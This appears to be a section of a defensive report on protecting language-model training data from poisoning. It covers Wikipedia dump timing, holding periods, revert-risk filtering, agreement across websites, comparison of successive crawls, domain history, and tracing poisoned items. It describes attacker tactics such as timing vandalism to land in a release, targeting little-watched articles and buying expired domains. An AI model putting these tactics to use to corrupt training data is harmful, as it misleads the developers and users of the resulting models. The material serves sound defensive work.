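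Carlini and colleagues compare review windows of five minutes and one day. On English Wikipedia, editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the longer window cuts the share that remains by a factor of five, from 50% to 10%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles in the release would need about 2,500 well-timed edits instead of 500. The gain is smaller against an attacker with worse timing. If the edits have to go in an hour early, about 32% survive without the longer window, so the improvement is roughly threefold.

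The publisher should apply only reversions by trusted editors. If it accepted every later edit, the attacker could wait and vandalise the article just before the release. If it accepted reversions from anyone, the attacker could use them to remove accurate text.

Users can get a month-long review period without waiting for Wikimedia to adopt this. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, so someone who has pinned November's dump can check the edit history in December, find versions in the dump that editors have since undone, and replace them with the versions the editors restored.

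### Edits that reviewers miss

A longer wait will not remove an edit that no editor ever notices, such as a false date, and the 90% figure leaves such edits out. Carlini and colleagues also warn that Δ varies between articles, and that an attacker could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators. The researchers are particularly concerned about gradual changes that affect a model but look valid to a human reader.

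The waiting period should therefore depend on how many editors watch the article. A few hours may be enough for a page watched by hundreds, while a page that nobody watches might need weeks, or a check by someone the publisher pays.

The publisher also has to decide which editors to trust. Attackers can meet a simple rule, such as a minimum number of past edits, by making enough harmless edits. Wikipedia's existing ranks are a better guide because other editors have to grant many of them. Even so, Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, says that a single revision by even the most trusted editor is not a strong sign of reliability, and that trust grows as more people revise the text.

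### Wikimedia's plan for delayed copies

Wikimedia had considered something similar before the poisoning research. *Okapi* (RBrounley_WMF, 2020) described a plan for five versions of every text-based project. Companies that reused Wikipedia's text had complained of picking up vandalism before editors removed it. One version would contain every edit at once. The other four would delay edits, with longer waits for edits by people who had not logged in, and would require a minimum score from ORES, a program that rated edit quality.

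The table gives the planned waits. The last column shows how many reversions English Wikipedia editors had made within the longer wait, according to measurements by Carlini and colleagues.

| Planned version | Wait for an edit with a good enough score | Wait for an anonymous edit | Reversions already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | about 65% |
| Level 3 | 30 minutes | 1 hour | about 68% |
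| Level 4 | 3 hours | 12 hours | between 68% and 90% |
| Level 5 | 6 hours | 1 day | about 90% |

The foundation's researchers objected that nobody had tested these thresholds. One wrote that "6 hours for all projects is most likely wrong", because the right wait depends on how many people read, edit and watch a page. Another pointed out that software such as ORES is good at detecting racial slurs and strings of random characters but cannot check whether a vaccine's release date is correct. The plan would also have classed an anonymous user as trusted after 100 edits, although several people probably share an internet address with that many edits.

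The researchers recommended publishing the underlying measurements and letting each user decide what to accept. The discussion contains no record that the five versions launched. Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Changelog* lists daily files under the name Okapi from December 2020 but does not mention safety levels. The service now does roughly what the researchers advised.

### How Wikimedia produces its copies in 2026

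Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness in the dumps before Carlini and colleagues published. There is no sign that Wikimedia has since adopted either random order or a holding period.

In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation decided, for reasons other than preventing poisoning, to publish a new set of exports and retire two of the older XML dumps. It kept a third, `pages-articles`, which contains the current text of the articles and still comes from the old system. People who use that file may therefore still be vulnerable to the attack the researchers described, which exploited the dump's predictable order.

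The new exports come from a central table that records edits as they happen. A job regularly compares the table with the main database and repairs any differences, according to a design note on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. The old method of predicting when the program would reach an article may not work on these exports, but the foundation does not say in its announcement how the export selects the version of each article.

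A possible weakness of this design is that the table could miss a reversion, and the export would then contain vandalism that editors had already removed. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review* reports that a check of the 1.4 million revisions from 28 August 2025 found problems equal in number to about 0.3% of them. Problems were much more common on newly created wikis. A later check with a more careful method found nothing missing from a day of edits to the German and Italian Wikipedias.

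The new exports also improve integrity checking. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes a file of SHA-256 hashes that comes with each export and replaces the older MD5 and SHA-1 checksums. The system writes this file only after an export succeeds, so its presence shows that the export is complete.

Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial service, also has a fixed schedule. Its *Snapshot API* documentation says that updates start at midnight UTC each day and recommends downloading new files between 4:00 and 8:00. Free accounts get a new copy on the first of each month. An attacker can therefore tell which night matters most for free users, although the documentation does not say when the text of an individual article becomes final.

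The files can also contain a few articles that editors have already deleted, and under 1% of articles may appear more than once. For duplicates, the documentation advises keeping the copy with the highest revision number, which is the latest. Deleted articles disappear from the next snapshot, so a user who waits a month can remove them by comparing the two snapshots.

### Applying risk scores to an existing copy

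Each article in these files comes with the number of editors watching the page, any restrictions on who may edit it, and a revert-risk score, all of which users can filter on. The revert-risk score is a machine-learning model's estimate of the chance that editors will undo the latest edit. Wikimedia Enterprise added it in May 2024 to replace ORES.

Wikimedia Enterprise does not apply a filter itself. Its *What are Credibility Signals* says that the signals are not judgements of whether edits are good or bad. Its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that users take the latest edit or wait for the next one, depending on how much risk they accept.

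A filter would catch far more in some languages than in others. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* gives results for edits made from August 2024 onwards. For each language, the foundation's engineers chose the threshold at which the model wrongly flagged 15% of unreverted edits. The table shows how many of the reverted edits the model flagged at that threshold.

| Wikipedia | Edits that editors reverted | Share the model flagged |
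|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 4,914 | 97% |
| German | 135,169 | 80% |
| Hindi | 7,966 | 57% |
| Japanese | 55,274 | 56% |
| Cantonese | 1,742 | 40% |
| Malay | 8,896 | 30% |

The size of the edition does not explain the differences, since the model did far better on Lithuanian than on Japanese. A user who filters a multilingual dataset should therefore check the results for each language. The threshold also has to vary, from 0.35 for Lithuanian to 0.94 for Malay, because a single threshold would flag far too much in some languages and too little in others.

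Most flagged edits are harmless. On German Wikipedia, editors reverted only 18% of the edits that the model flagged. In Wikimedia Enterprise's own example, an edit to the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics scored 0.72, although the editor's comment described simplifying one table cell.

False alarms cause much less data loss here than they do for images that fail a hash check. If an article's latest version looks risky, the user can take the previous version, which usually contains nearly the same text.

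The score has two weaknesses that matter against a deliberate attacker. It covers only the latest edit, so it can miss a false statement if someone else later makes a harmless spelling correction. The model also learned from the edits that people tend to revert, so a plausible wrong date in a well-written sentence may get a low score. The user can address the first weakness by scoring every edit from the past month, but addressing the second requires someone who knows the right date.

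Some Wikipedias also let experienced editors mark a version as reviewed. Wikimedia Enterprise includes this in the `version.is_flagged_stable` field, and a user could keep the latest reviewed version of each article. A review is stronger evidence than a score because a person has looked at the text, but only some wikis have reviews. According to MediaWiki's *Extension:FlaggedRevs*, no Wikimedia wiki has installed the reviewing system since 2014. A user should check that a wiki uses the system before treating its unreviewed versions as suspicious.

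### Agreement between independent websites

A waiting period does not help on most of the web because it has no equivalent of Wikipedia's editors. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a user could instead require agreement across websites, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many of them. An attacker would then have to control several sites instead of one.

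Deciding which sites are independent is difficult. To get 1,000 false pairs past a rule that requires each pair to appear on three websites, an attacker has to publish 3,000 copies, but three cheap domains could host them all. The rule is more effective if the publisher counts owners instead of domains, although owners can hide their identity.

Research on propaganda shows that simply counting sites could be badly misleading. The Pravda network republishes the same material on many websites, so a false claim could appear on far more sites than a three-site rule requires. Copying by unconnected people has the same effect. Waight and colleagues found scripted Chinese news mostly on sites with no known link to the government or the press.

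Requiring agreement between websites also fails on subjects that few people write about. A true statement about a small town may appear on only one website, and the rule would discard it. A few planted pages could also have the most influence on these subjects. Agreement is therefore more useful for deciding what to examine than what to keep. A publisher should count the copies before removing duplicates, since removing them destroys the evidence.

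### Comparing successive crawls

A dataset publisher can require content to appear in two crawls at least a month apart. This extends Wikipedia's waiting period to the rest of the web, because a change has to last from one crawl to the next. It would exclude text that an intruder added to a website for a few days, or a planted comment that a moderator soon deleted. It would not exclude anything that a site's owner put there on purpose.

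Common Crawl's index lists a digest of each page, so a publisher can identify unchanged pages without comparing their text. If the digests from two crawls match, the page has not changed. If they differ, the change may be trivial, because a new date or advertisement is enough to alter the digest. The publisher then has to compare the text and keep the paragraphs that appear in both versions. This delays all new material by at least one crawl, and pages that the second crawl did not visit need a separate rule.

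Comparing whole websites can reveal a different kind of change. DFRLab's count of pages from the Pravda network's main English site rose from 37 to about 40,000 in a year. A publisher tracking page counts per domain would have noticed that increase without reading the articles. A new, legitimate news site could grow just as fast, so the increase is only a reason to look more closely.

### The age and ownership of a source

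A website's history gives some indication of its reliability. D'Ignazi and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts whether a web domain is a reliable source from how Wikipedia's editors use it in references. How long a domain had stayed in the references was among the best predictors, though it worked less well in smaller languages. This measure is more informative than the domain's age alone because it shows that editors had many chances to remove the domain and did not.

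A domain's age can also mislead, because someone who buys an expired domain acquires its past reputation. The publisher should check when the current owner registered the domain, and treat the site as new if its reputation predates that registration.

Published ratings cover only a small part of the web. English Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources ranks a few hundred websites. Wikimedia's *WikiSignals.org* describes a newer service that provides registration dates and reliability ratings for more than 70,000 websites. LAION-400M alone has images from 5.6 million domains, so the ratings would cover little more than 1% of them even if every rated site were included.

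Checking a source's history is better for catching bought domains than for catching owners who decide to poison their own established websites, because those sites have clean histories. The Poison Fountain project depends on such owners. A patient attacker can also get around the check by registering a domain years in advance.

### Filtering by content

Filters are already a normal part of building a dataset, but recent evidence on them is mixed. They removed most of the planted comments in tests by Graf and colleagues but let through nearly all of Poison Fountain's code in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

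Both results make sense if filters mostly test a document's form. Planted comments can be repetitive or sit on low-quality pages, whereas the faulty code looked like ordinary code. A filter could check the substance of code by running it and discarding whatever fails, which would catch some misused programming interfaces but not a function that runs and gives the wrong answer. To check factual text, it would need a trusted source to compare with, which doesn't exist for most of the web.

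A publisher can combine these checks so that an attacker has to defeat several at once. A page from a newly registered domain, with claims that appear nowhere else and were absent from the previous crawl, deserves a review even if no single one of those facts would justify removing it.

### Tracing poison found later

Some malicious content will get past all of this, and people may discover it only after models have trained on it. A pinned snapshot then lets the publisher and users find out who received it. Suppose that an investigator identifies one bad image and that the publisher has kept the manifest of every version in a folder. One command lists the affected versions:

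```
grep -l "HASH_OF_BAD_FILE" manifests/*.txt
```

If each training run recorded the name of its dataset version, investigators can search the training logs for the affected versions to find which runs used them. A manifest lists files as stored, so to match a picture taken from the original website, investigators have to compare its hash with the raw-file hashes in the metadata.

Searching by hash finds only exact copies, and an attacker will probably have planted more than one file. The publisher can use the other fields in the record to look for the others. If the bad image came from a domain that changed hands on 3 May, the publisher can list every item fetched from that domain after 3 May and review them together.

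Users should record the revision number of each Wikipedia article to identify its text, because the hashes in the new exports cover large compressed files that each contain many articles. If editors later discover that a group of accounts had been inserting false statements, users can look up those accounts' edits and check which articles in the dataset contain them. Wikimedia's engineers have set up automatic deletion of older export files, so users should keep their own copy.

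Someone who trained on an unpinned URL list may be unable to do any of this, because a new download shows only what the websites serve today.

Once the publisher has found the poisoned items, it can remove them and publish a new version with a list of the changes. This protects future users but does not change models already trained on the old version. Developers of those models can retrain without the poisoned items, or test for the behaviour the attacker wanted the models to learn. The pinned copy makes both easier, because developers can see exactly what the poisoned items contained and repeat the original training run with only those items removed.
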